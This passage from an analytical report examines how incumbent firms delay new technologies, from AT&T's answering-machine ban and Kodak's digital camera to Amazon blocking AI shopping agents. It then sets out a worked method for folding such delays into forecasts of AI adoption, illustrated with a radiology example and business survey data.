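Amazon's public position suggests that it might refuse even an agent that solved these problems. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that outside shopping apps should be open about what they are doing and should accept a store's choice to turn them away. She compared them to food delivery apps, which need the cooperation of restaurants. This position doesn't prove that Amazon wants to protect its advertising, and Perplexity and its lawyers, who make that claim most directly, have an obvious interest in it. But protecting advertising and control over recommendations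 would explain why Amazon claims a right broad enough to exclude a perfectly safe agent, while security alone would not.

### Blocking Meta's agent

The August ruling prevented Amazon from using the injunction against Perplexity but did not require it to serve agents, so Amazon could still keep them out without winning in court. On September 20, ten days after the court refused to reconsider, Amazon began blocking Muse, an agent that Meta had launched a few days earlier. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup describing "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" as a violation of the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers accept.

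Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon's store from the assistant. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to the first report of the block, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). It complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent uses passwords and payment details from secure storage without being able to see them. That would reduce the risk of the agent revealing a password, but Meta would still be storing it.

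The appeals court's reasoning may protect Muse less than it protects Comet. TechSpot describes Muse as running on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If so, Meta's computers presumably request pages from Amazon directly. A court could still decide that the user is the visitor and is only using Meta's computer, but it could not rely on the finding that the agent's maker never contacts Amazon's servers.

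Technical blocking is also limited, because an agent that runs in an ordinary browser on the customer's computer can look much like a person, and Amazon has to keep finding new ways to detect it. Chesney noted that Amazon's employees had spent many hours developing tools to block Comet, at a cost of well over $5,000. That is trivial for a company defending $68 billion in revenue, but the cost would rise if agents became harder to recognize. Stricter checks would also stop some human customers.

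### Other websites

By October 2026, many other websites were turning agents away. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length from a Verge report that names companies on both sides.

| Company | Policy toward AI agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | Block agents from customer accounts, citing security |
| Delta Air Lines | Prevents agents from booking tickets for users |
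| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program |
| Walmart, Best Buy, Gap, Sephora | Work with Meta so that Muse can shop on their sites |
| Shopify | Has opened its network of online stores to agents |

The banks are the best evidence that a company may block agents for reasons other than advertising. They do not depend on showing ads to people who check their balances, and an agent's mistake could lose a customer's savings. Walmart is a closer comparison with Amazon. It faces similar risks from wrong orders and stolen passwords, yet it chose to work with Meta. Walmart may also have more to gain if agents bring it customers who would otherwise have shopped at Amazon.

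Yelp's policy suggests that some companies block AI agents because they want to be paid for access. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, calls the policy "a price list, not a principle." If agents' makers paid Amazon enough to replace the lost advertising revenue, Amazon might admit their agents too, and the delay would last only until the companies agreed on a price.

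Other blocks are accidental. Parvez (2026) explains in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that websites may mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies their content in bulk. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that tests that check whether a visitor is human have stopped agents even at Walmart. Users have reported that agents no longer work on Cars.com and Amtrak's website, but those companies may not have blocked them on purpose. A count of failed visits would therefore overstate how often companies block agents to protect their business.

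Better identification could reduce the accidental blocks. According to the same summary, Meta, Walmart, Stripe and other companies are developing an open standard for how agents communicate with businesses. Cloudflare, which sells websites protection from unwanted traffic, argues that websites bear the burden of nearly all 14 problems it associates with agents. One is that a website can detect an agent but not identify the person using it, so it may have to block thousands of customers to stop one who is abusing the service. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a partial remedy, a code called a Hashed User ID that lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent.

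A standard that made agents identify themselves reliably would weaken the security argument for blocking all of them. It would also make blocking easier, because sites could recognize the agents.

### How long shoppers have waited

Amazon's request in late 2024 caused its longest documented delay to Perplexity's agents, which lasted less than a year if Perplexity complied until it released Comet. The injunction added a few days at most, and Amazon's early technical block added an unknown amount of time. Within days of Muse's launch, its users lost access to Amazon, and by October Meta was making agreements with other retailers instead of fighting the block.

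These delays apply to one store. A Muse user can send the agent to Walmart or order from Amazon themselves, losing mainly convenience and automatic price comparison. But Amazon accounts for a large share of online shopping, so an agent that cannot use it is less useful, and fewer people may adopt agents as a result.

The courts have not yet decided whether Perplexity broke any law or contract. Amazon's Conditions of Use are an agreement between Amazon and its customers, so they may not bind Perplexity. Amazon could instead enforce the terms against its customers, for example by suspending the accounts of people who use agents. It would not need a court to do this, but it would be punishing shoppers whose business it wants to keep.

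## What the cases share and where they differ

Whether an incumbent can stop other companies from selling a new product predicts how long the product will be delayed better than the damage it could do to the incumbent. AT&T kept answering machines out of American offices for up to 14 years, though they did the telephone business no harm. Kodak barely delayed the digital camera, which went on to destroy most of the film business.

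The table gives a range for how long the existing business delayed deployment in each case. A range is well supported if good evidence shows what other companies sold and when, and weak if it depends on thin records or an uncertain assumption.

| Case | Technically ready | First sale or release by anyone | Wide use | Incumbent's lever | What ended the delay | Delay from the business model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
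| Answering machine | 1936 (large offices) | 1936 (Switzerland) | Mid-1990s (US homes) | Shelved its own machine, banned others | Bell leasing from 1950, FCC rulings from 1968 | Offices: up to 14 years (well supported). Homes: a few years, 10 at most (weak) |
| Digital camera | 1994 (consumers) | 1986 (newspapers, laboratories) | 2002 | Withheld a 1989 camera | Kodak's own 1991 camera | Professionals: 0–2 years (weak). Consumers: about 0 (well supported) |
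| 3.5-inch disk drive | 1983 | 1983 | About 1992 | Postponed their own small drives | Competition from new firms | Incumbents: about 1 year (weak). Buyers: about 0 (well supported) |
| Internet calls | 2002 (US homes) | 1995 | About 2016 (US, projected) | Blocked or prohibited rival services | FCC inquiries, Dutch and EU laws | US homes: a few months (well supported). US mobile: up to 15 months (well supported). Some European mobile users: a few years (weak) |
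| Acquired drugs | Mostly never | Varies | Varies | Bought rival projects and ended them | Usually nothing | 1–5 drugs lost a year (weak) |
| Chatbots | 2021 (entertainment) | 2022 | Early 2023 | Withheld its own | ChatGPT | 0–9 months (weak) |
| Shopping agents | 2024–2025 | 2024–2025 | Not yet | Requests, a lawsuit, technical blocks | Not over | Under 1 year so far, at one store (total unknown) |

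Google held back for up to 18 months, but the chatbot range in the table is shorter because it covers only the delay attributed to protecting search ads. Google's fear for its reputation was probably a larger reason, so the range includes no more than half of that time.

### Withholding and gatekeeping

A company that withholds a product delays buyers' access only until a rival launches one. If each capable rival has a 10 percent chance of launching in any given year, independently of the others, buyers wait an average of 10 years with one rival and about a year and a half with ten.

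The disk drive makers' hesitation did buyers little harm because many new firms were already selling the smaller drives. Kodak likewise could not stop Sony, Canon or other electronics companies from selling digital cameras. Google had fewer capable rivals, so the public had to wait for OpenAI, or for Google's engineers to leave and start again elsewhere.

A gatekeeper can stop every rival at once. AT&T's ban applied to all manufacturers of answering machines, so having more manufacturers would not have brought the machines to customers sooner. But a gatekeeper loses this power when customers can go around it. American telephone companies could not block calls on cable companies' wires, and shoppers whose agent cannot use Amazon can send it to Walmart.

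Buying rivals removes them one at a time, so it should work best when there are few, and the drug data fit this.

### Conditions for a long delay

Among these incumbents, only AT&T combined three advantages. Rivals needed its permission to launch a machine that connected directly to its network, most customers had no other telephone network to use, and for decades regulators mostly upheld its ban on unapproved connections.

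Regulators strongly affected how long blocking lasted. The FCC took seven years to dismiss the Hush-A-Phone complaint, but it settled with Madison River 20 days after opening its inquiry into blocked internet calls. In Europe, where no general rule prohibited such blocking until 2016, some mobile operators could restrict internet calls for years. A lack of regulatory oversight may also help companies that buy rivals, since acquisitions of overlapping drug projects cluster just below the size at which companies must report a deal.

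One long delay is not enough to show that these conditions matter in general. Broader evidence on regulators comes from two economists, Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*. In their model, the maker of an old technology can pay legislators to regulate a new one before it arrives. The regulation raises the unit cost of supplying the new technology from c to c + t. Buyers switch to it anyway if

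d × (c / (c + t))^a ≥ 1,

where d is the new technology's output relative to the old one's from the same quantity of inputs, and a measures how strongly output responds to that quantity. If a is 0.5 and regulation doubles the cost, d must be at least 1.41. A technology that is 60 percent better spreads despite the regulation, so the old producer has no reason to pay for it. A technology that is only 20 percent better does not spread yet, and the old producer will pay up to the profit it earns from the extra time. Legislators accept if the payment covers the political cost of passing the regulation and the risk of losing office.

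The model predicts that institutions that make legislators cheap to lobby will slow technologies with a close predecessor more than those without one. Comin and Hobijn found this pattern in data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries. Technologies with a competing predecessor spread more slowly, relative to the others, under military or less democratic governments and where courts were ineffective. Comin and Hobijn also describe the historical examples of railroads in nineteenth-century China and telephones in Japan under the military regime of 1932 to 1945.

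They had no direct measure of lobbying, so they inferred its effect from the difference between the two groups of technologies. This is more convincing than simply comparing countries, because bad government in general should slow both groups.

AT&T fits the model only partly. The United States had elections and independent courts, which should have made barriers hard to maintain, but a court did not rule against AT&T until 1956, 45 years after the ban began. AT&T could write the ban into its own terms of service without any legislation, which left challengers to get it overturned. Amazon has a similar advantage through its Conditions of Use.

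### Ordinary adoption lags

New technologies spread slowly even when nobody obstructs them. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. In an earlier version, Comin and Hobijn (2008) put the average at 47 years and the median at 35.

The adoption dates are inferred from how each country's use of a technology grew, since growth is steep soon after adoption and flattens later. For steam and motor ships, the inferred dates are 1813 for the United States (25 years after the first American steamboat patent), 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

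The lags have become much shorter. In the 2008 version, a technology's lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later it was invented. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and found an average lag of 41 years. The average was 51 years for the telephone, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet, and 2 for fourth-generation mobile networks.

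These figures cover the time from invention, which usually comes before technical readiness, to a country's first use of the technology, long before most people there have it. They also average rich countries with poor ones. They therefore don't measure the deployment gap, and subtracting 45 years from the answering machine's history wouldn't show how long AT&T delayed it.

The 2008 estimates of adoption lags leave room for obstruction by incumbents. Some technologies are slow to spread everywhere, and some countries are slow to adopt everything. Those two patterns left 17 percent of the variance in lags unexplained, which corresponds to a typical deviation of about 16 years. Delays caused by an incumbent blocking one technology in one country would be part of that remainder, along with the effects of wars, measurement errors and much else. Decade-long delays of this kind could therefore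 be fairly common even though the two patterns explain most of the variance.

A closer comparison is the time between a product's launch and the rapid growth of its sales. *The Incumbent's Curse?* (Chandy and Tellis, 2000) cites research that put the average at 17.7 years for products introduced before the Second World War and 5.8 years for those introduced after it. The 3.5-inch drive took about five years, as did consumer digital cameras, from the QuickTake in 1994 to worldwide sales of a million in 1999. Both are close to the postwar average, which supports the finding that incumbents did not hold buyers back much.

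The answering machine spread far more slowly. Sales took off in the early 1980s, about 30 years after Bell companies began leasing the machines. AT&T's rules probably account for some of the extra 25 years or so, but high prices also kept most households from buying one.

### Factory electrification

American factories took decades to electrify, although the technology worked and suppliers wanted to sell it. Steam engines provided around 80 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1900, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors provided about 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

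David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start of factory electrification largely to the factories that already existed. Suppose that running a steam-powered factory costs 100 a year, running an electric one costs 80, and building either costs the equivalent of 40 a year. Anyone building a new factory should choose electricity, because the total is 120 a year rather than 140 for steam. But the owner of a working steam factory should keep it, because its construction cost is already spent, and running it costs 100 a year while building and running an electric replacement costs 120. Electricity then spreads only as old factories wear out or production expands.

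Many owners compromised with group drive, adding electric motors to their existing equipment so that each motor turned a shaft that powered several machines. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be lighter, single-story buildings with machines arranged in the order of production. A repair in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

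Electricity also became cheaper after 1914, as large power stations replaced small generators inside factories. Investment in new plants was high in the 1920s, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. During that decade, manufacturing output grew more than 5 percent a year faster than the labor and capital used to produce it, compared with less than 1 percent a year faster over about the previous three decades.

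Some factory owners may have waited too long to electrify. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron used records of individual North Carolina manufacturers and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Still, the owners had an understandable reason to wait, and the delay did not require makers of steam engines to obstruct anyone.

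In some cases, the existing assets that delayed the new technology belonged to its buyers, not its sellers. For example, many households already had a working telephone, which delayed the adoption of internet calling. These delays can last longer than those that sellers cause, because a rival's launch does not end them.

### What the famous cases leave out

People remember the answering machine and the digital camera because both became common. If magnetic recording had failed, few historians would have searched AT&T's archive for Hickman's notebook. Choosing cases from technologies that succeeded makes incumbents look more shortsighted than they are, because an incumbent that ignores a bad idea attracts little attention.

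In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt radiation imaging. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, improvements in other scanners instead confined ultrasound to specialized uses such as prenatal care. An X-ray equipment maker that had neglected ultrasound would have been right to do so, and nobody would cite its decision as a case of delay.

Chandy and Tellis noticed a similar problem in research on whether incumbents rarely introduce radical new products. Most of the evidence came from case studies of specialized products, and the few studies of several products relied on convenient examples. They studied a larger set of consumer durables and office products and concluded that this conventional wisdom may not always be valid. The most precise estimate for the cases here is Igami's finding that cannibalization caused roughly half of the incumbents' lag, but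 it comes from an industry that Christensen considered unlike any other in the history of business.

Selection can also make delays look too short, because historians can measure only those that have ended. Suppose incumbents suppress ten technologies. Six reach the market after five years, and four never do. Anyone who studies only those six will report an average delay of five years and leave out the four worst losses.

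The drug study largely avoids this problem because its database includes projects that never reached the market, but most industries have no comparable record. Permanent suppression is probably rarer where others can easily arrive at the same idea, as German engineers did with magnetic tape while AT&T's recorder sat unused. It is more plausible for a drug, because another company might have to repeat years of trials.

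The dispute over shopping agents suffers less from hindsight, since nobody yet knows whether the agents will become common.

### Incumbents that replaced their own products

Some incumbents launch the product that replaces their own. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, when the iPod music player was one of its two main businesses. By 2009 iPod sales were slowing. AppleInsider's *iPhone, iPod touch "cannibalizing" traditional iPod market* quotes Apple's chief financial officer, Peter Oppenheimer, as expecting traditional players to decline "as we cannibalize ourselves." He said Apple had created the iPhone partly because it expected people to lose interest in such players.

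In terms of the waiting model, Apple expected F, its yearly profit from the old product, to fall whether or not it launched a phone. The iPhone could also bring in far more than the iPod sales it replaced, because it took Apple into a market where it had no existing sales to lose. Tim Cook, then a senior executive, told analysts in 2007 that Apple wanted a third great business alongside the Mac and the iPod, according to Fortune's *Live Apple FY Q3 07 earnings call 2 p.m. PST* (2007). He warned that its competitors in phones were large and entrenched.

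Cook later said that Apple never feared cannibalization, because if it did, another company would take the sales (Quartz, *Tim Cook is absolutely right. Apple must embrace cannibalism*). This is the argument for preemption, but he made it after the iPhone had succeeded. Apple also agreed to help its partner AT&T protect an old product by keeping internet calls off AT&T's cellular network.

Netflix had a harder choice, because streaming was less profitable than renting DVDs by mail. The company launched streaming in January 2007. A decade later, MIDiA Research's *Netflix And The Tenth Anniversary Of Video Streaming* estimated Netflix's profit margins at 49 percent on DVDs and 10 percent on streaming. At those margins, Netflix needed $4.90 of streaming revenue to replace the profit from each dollar of DVD revenue.

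Netflix reduced the risk by offering both DVD rental and streaming. In October 2007 it told investors that it would continue to expand DVD rental while investing in internet delivery (Netflix, 2007). Its chief executive, Reed Hastings, described the goal as a single service that combined the two. Customers could therefore try streaming without canceling their DVDs, much as Kodak had hoped people would combine film with digital images. But a Netflix customer could eventually give up DVDs and keep streaming, while every Photo CD required a roll of film.

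Netflix kept to its strategy of switching to streaming even as it lost DVD customers. After abruptly raising its prices in 2011, it expected its DVD service to lose 3 million subscribers in one quarter, about a fifth of the total, according to a Financial Times column quoted in *Netflix 2011*. Streaming subscriptions, which the new prices were meant to encourage, were expected to stay flat or fall. In the second quarter of 2012, Netflix lost over 800,000 more DVD customers. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *Netflix has an identity problem* (2012) blamed part of that loss on Redbox, a competitor that could offer Warner Bros. discs about two months earlier.

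Disney moved from hand-drawn to computer animation by working with Pixar and later buying it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Disney's strengths were in marketing, distribution and theme parks, all of which could also serve computer-animated films. Disney gained by keeping Pixar's technology in use, unlike a drug company that buys a competitor to close it.

Apple, Netflix and Disney each had valuable assets that the new product could use: Apple's reputation and designers, Netflix's subscribers, and Disney's distribution. Kodak's skill in coating film was of little use in making cameras. Fujifilm had similar skills and survived mainly by applying them to other products, such as cosmetics and industrial coatings. Apple, Netflix and Disney also could not have stopped rivals from launching competing products, so waiting would not have protected their old products for long.

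Market dominance alone does not predict which incumbents will act this way. *What Will the Future Bring?* (Chandy, Prabhu and Antia, 2002) separates a firm's investment in the current technology from its share of the current market to explain why some dominant firms invest aggressively in new technology and others do not. J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul found that incumbents were more likely than smaller firms to pursue technological opportunities, and more likely to succeed, according to *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

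Apple, Netflix and Disney are famous because their decisions worked, so they are no more representative than Kodak. Sony moved from television tubes to digital displays and lost money. A professor interviewed for the review of Christensen's cases thought Sony should have recognized that it lacked advantages and prepared to leave the market.

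## What the delay means for AI forecasts

Incumbents can delay the sale and use of an AI system much more easily than they can delay its invention. How much delay a forecaster should allow for therefore depends on whether the forecast is about a capability existing, being sold, being widely used by people or businesses, or changing output or jobs.

*Position* (Lee, 2026) draws similar distinctions for forecasts about work and warns that capability does not imply adoption. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on which jobs AI will affect, found that the usual measures assess whether AI could do a job's tasks but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how fast employers adopt it.

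### How the wording matters

Suppose a forecaster in 2019 had to predict when a company would describe a chatbot that talked almost as sensibly as a person, and when the public could use one. The first date was arguably January 2020, when Google published its Meena paper. The second came 34 months later, with the release of ChatGPT. Google's caution about releasing its chatbot could affect only the second date.

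Capability questions often depend on benchmarks such as Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of legal assignments. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the share the best model completed in full rose from about 7 percent in May 2026 to 25 percent in October. Someone predicting when that share will reach 50 percent can ignore how law firms charge their clients. Business models would matter only if they led a developer to underfund the research or keep its best results private.

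Questions about use are more sensitive to wording. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Until November 2025, it asked about AI "in producing goods or services," and about 10 percent of businesses reported using it. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes how the bureau broadened the question to "any of its business functions." The first figure under the new wording was 17.3 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A forecaster who bet in October that the rate would stay below 15 percent for the rest of the year could have lost because of the new wording alone. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," which could shift the answers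 again.

Neither wording reveals much about incumbents' resistance. A law firm that uses AI to write marketing emails counts as a user even if it keeps AI out of its billable work. The answer to a question about the share of contracts that AI reviews without a lawyer would depend far more on how the firm bills.

Forecasting output or jobs requires more than forecasting adoption, because a firm can adopt AI and keep its staff and services as they are. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Such forecasts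 could be wrong if incumbents delay new services, even if the survey already counts those incumbents as AI users.

### Adding the delay to a forecast

If each of k firms has a chance p of launching a product in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^k. The average wait for the first launch, in years, is therefore

1 / (1 − (1 − p)^k).

The table uses a 10 percent yearly chance for each firm.

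| Firms able to launch | Average wait | Chance of a launch within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 19% |
| 2 | 5.3 years | 34% |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 65% |
| 10 | 1.5 years | 88% |

The formula counts in whole years. If firms can launch at any time during the year, each wait is about half a year shorter, so the wait with five firms is 1.9 years. For questions with a deadline, the last column is more useful than the average, because a few very long waits pull the average up. With one firm, the average wait is 10 years, but a launch within seven years is more likely than not.

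The weakest assumption is that the firms' delays are independent. If all five firms are waiting for the same court ruling, or fear the same scandal, the wait may be nearly as long as with one firm.

If a gatekeeper must also consent, its delay adds to the wait for firms. A gatekeeper that takes four years on average raises the five-firm wait from 2.4 years to 6.4. With fifty firms, the total would still be 5 years. These totals are too high if the gatekeeper starts considering whether to consent before the first product is ready.

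These waits include every cause of delay. A forecaster can estimate the part caused by existing businesses by doing the calculation twice, first with the launch chances of firms that have no old product to protect and then with the incumbents' lower chances. Igami's disk drive study suggests halving the first set of chances as a starting point for the second, though that probably overstates the effect because cannibalization caused only part of the incumbents' lag.

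### An example: X-rays without a radiologist

Software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist would need a gatekeeper's consent if an insurer has to agree to pay for it. Radiologists paid by insurers for each interpretation also have a reason to object. In 2020, American radiologists' professional bodies told the Food and Drug Administration that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a physician's confirmation, according to *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026). The professional bodies argued that the performance of autonomous AI might be uncertain or vary between hospitals.

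The following numbers are assumptions chosen to show the method. The software is technically ready and cleared for sale at the start of 2027, and five companies could sell it. Each would have a 30 percent chance of launching it in any year if it had no old product to protect. But three of them already sell assistive software to radiologists and do not want to offend these customers, which halves each one's chance to 15 percent. Once the software is on sale, the insurer has a 50 percent chance of agreeing to pay for it in any year, or 25 percent if radiologists lobby against it to protect their fees. Hospitals then take five years to use the software for half of the X-rays it could report.

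| Step | Without resistance | With resistance |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Insurer agrees to pay | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Spread to half of suitable X-rays | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Total | 8.2 years | 10.4 years |

Resistance moves the expected date of wide use from early 2035 to mid-2037. It delays the first sale by about three months and does not change the forecast for the capability itself. Nearly all of the extra delay comes from the insurer, so forecasters should study the insurer's incentives more closely than the software companies'.

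If only one company can make the software and it is one of the reluctant ones, the software's average time to launch would rise from 3.3 years to 6.7, a larger increase than lobbying causes. If hospitals could instead buy the software from their own budgets, without the insurer's consent, existing businesses would delay it by only the three months.

Any effect on radiologists' jobs could take longer still. In Fooken and colleagues' model, a policymaker whom providers can influence may approve AI widely but require more paid reviews than patients would choose. Wide use could therefore arrive when forecast while radiologists still write most of the reports.

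### What the adoption figures show

The Census Bureau's survey is the broadest regular measure of AI use by American businesses. It samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks each to respond every 12 weeks for a year. From November 2025 to February 2026, it included extra questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, or around 10 percent. At that rate, the results could be biased if AI users were more or less likely than others to respond.

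Under the broader wording, the national rate rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it averaged 40.7 percent over the latest six surveys. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the May rate at 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and around 14 percent in retail.

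Much of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of AI-using firms used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help with tasks, not to replace them or create new ones. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 2.3 percent said AI had increased their total employment in the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change.

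*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. A language model scored each company from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business), based on paragraphs about AI in the annual report it must file with the government. In 2025, 11 percent of companies scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected financial results. The combined 21 percent was up from 5 percent in 2022. Companies face legal penalties for misleading statements in these reports, which should limit exaggeration, but they may leave out uses that investors would not care about. When averaged by industry, the scores were fairly consistent with the Census Bureau's figures (correlation of 0.76).

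*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to track how much companies use AI after adopting it. The total text output of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output for organizations that had joined by June 2025 grew nearly fourfold. This accounts for about half of the total growth, and a count of adopting firms would miss it. All five researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, and text output measures activity rather than value.

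None of these studies isolates resistance that comes from a firm's business model. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) comes closest because it records why some firms do not plan to use AI. The listed reasons include cost, immature technology, privacy, bias, a lack of skills or data, and legal restrictions, but not harm to the firm's own revenue. A firm with that worry would have to write it in under "Other" or choose another reason. Poets & Quants (2026) reports that 61.6 percent of non-adopters said AI was not applicable to their business. Most of them probably meant it, but a firm that sees no profitable way to use AI could also give that answer.

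Yu and colleagues attribute slow adoption to the cost of making AI accurate enough, the difficulty of reorganizing work, and the risks of a new technology. These explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from the paper's scores whether slow adoption reflects these factors or a wish to protect existing revenue. Chatterji and colleagues found that organizations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and spent more on research than public companies that did not. But they have no data on why the other companies didn't buy it, and some of those companies may use a competitor's AI.

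### Charging by the hour, user or review

Industries where AI could directly reduce what a seller bills are a better test. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour earns $4,000 from a ten-hour job. If AI saves two hours, the lawyer earns $3,200, unless they raise their rate to $500 or fill the two hours with other work.

Hourly billing has not kept lawyers from using AI. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reports that 71 percent of solo lawyers and 75 percent of small firms used AI in a 2026 survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms. But 86 percent of the solo practices and 78 percent of the small firms had not changed how they charge to account for it. The ABA Journal's *More than half of legal professionals expect AI to drive more work* describes another 2026 survey, in which 62 percent of legal professionals expected AI to reduce billable hours. More than half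 also said their revenue had increased while they were using AI, so many had not yet seen the expected loss.

Resistance may be stronger for the work that earns the most. Zhang and colleagues compared 41 large law firms using ratings of how well each had integrated AI. The firms in the highest tier averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, and those in the lowest averaged $1.61 million. This would be expected if the most profitable firms had the most to protect, but the correlation is modest (0.32). Another possible explanation is that clients with the most valuable cases prohibit AI because a mistake or leak would cost them more. The study cannot isolate the effect of hourly billing because it does not compare firms that bill by the hour with firms that charge fixed fees. The three researchers work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI.

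Lawyers mostly give other reasons for holding back. Attorney at Work cites a survey in which more than 80 percent of leaders at midsize firms said their lawyers feared AI, mainly because they did not trust its output. The article still suggests that hourly billing might be the biggest barrier. Distrust is reasonable when the best model fully completes only a quarter of the assignments on Harvey's benchmark. A firm that waits for more reliable AI is not delaying a technically ready product, at least for work that complex.

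Software companies that charge for each user face a similar loss. If a customer service department pays $100 a month per user for a program, and an AI agent lets it shrink from 1,000 employees to 200, the software company's monthly revenue from that department falls from $100,000 to $20,000. According to BCG's *Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Era of AI*, 40 percent of software buyers said their main way to spend less was to cut the number of users.

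At least two companies responded by changing their prices instead of holding back their agents. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that Intercom charges 99 cents for each customer problem its agent resolves, and that HubSpot moved to 50 cents per resolved conversation in April 2026. At Intercom's price, the software company in the example would need about 81,000 resolutions a month to replace its lost revenue. Software and services companies were the most advanced AI adopters in the S&P 500, with 77 percent scoring 4 or 5. This is only weak evidence against widespread withholding, because the score does not measure whether a company has released the products that would most reduce its number of users.

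Payment per review could have a delayed effect. In the model by Fooken and colleagues, AI first saves doctors time on work they still bill for. As it improves, it begins to replace the billed reviews as well. The doctors' gain per case is

s = B − θx,

where B is the savings they keep, x is the number of paid reviews lost per case, and θ is their profit on each review. Suppose AI saves a radiologist $25 per case and each review earns a $50 profit. While AI only assists, x is 0 and the radiologist gains $25. Once it replaces the review, x is 1 and the radiologist loses $25. Doctors therefore support the technology at first and oppose it later. If they can influence adoption but not the number of reviews required, the gap between actual adoption and what would be best for patients widens as AI improves.

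The model does not estimate how long the delay would last. Comparing countries might provide an estimate, since hospital doctors in Denmark earn salaries and lose no fee when software reads an X-ray. If Danish hospitals adopted such software years before similar American ones, payment per review would be a likely cause of the delay, although differences in regulation and liability would also need checking.

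### Whether forecasts already include the delay

A forecast based on historical adoption rates may already include the delay caused by incumbents. Telephones, computers and medical scanners all spread through economies where existing businesses had something to protect, so their average adoption time includes whatever delay those businesses caused. A forecaster who adds a separate allowance for incumbents counts that delay twice.

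The same objection applies to businesses' own forecasts. A firm that expects to use AI within six months presumably knows whether AI would hurt its sales. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared such expectations with later use, according to TechInformed. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. By the end of 2025, their forecasts were much more accurate. Just over 20 percent expected to use AI, and just over 21 percent did so in the second quarter of 2026. Lowering that forecast to account for delay by incumbents would have made it less accurate.

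The double-counting objection is correct about the average case, so a forecaster should add only the difference between the delay expected in a particular case and the delay already included in the historical average. Suppose similar technologies took ten years to spread, and incumbents caused one year of that. If a gatekeeper is likely to cause three years of delay this time, the forecast should be twelve years, not thirteen. If nobody can obstruct the technology, it should be nine. In the X-ray example, a forecaster who used the full history of medical scanners would already have counted the insurers' usual delays and should add only the delay beyond those.

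Incumbents may delay AI less than they usually delay new technologies. A start-up can rent a capable model from its developer immediately, without building a factory or repeating years of research, so many more firms can launch. Customers can also bypass the incumbents entirely. Zhang and colleagues found that people represented themselves in 16.8 percent of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 11.6 percent in 2022. After adjusting for earlier trends, they estimate that the share rose by 5.7 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases. AI is a plausible cause, because the increase was largest in several kinds of case that require a lot of writing.

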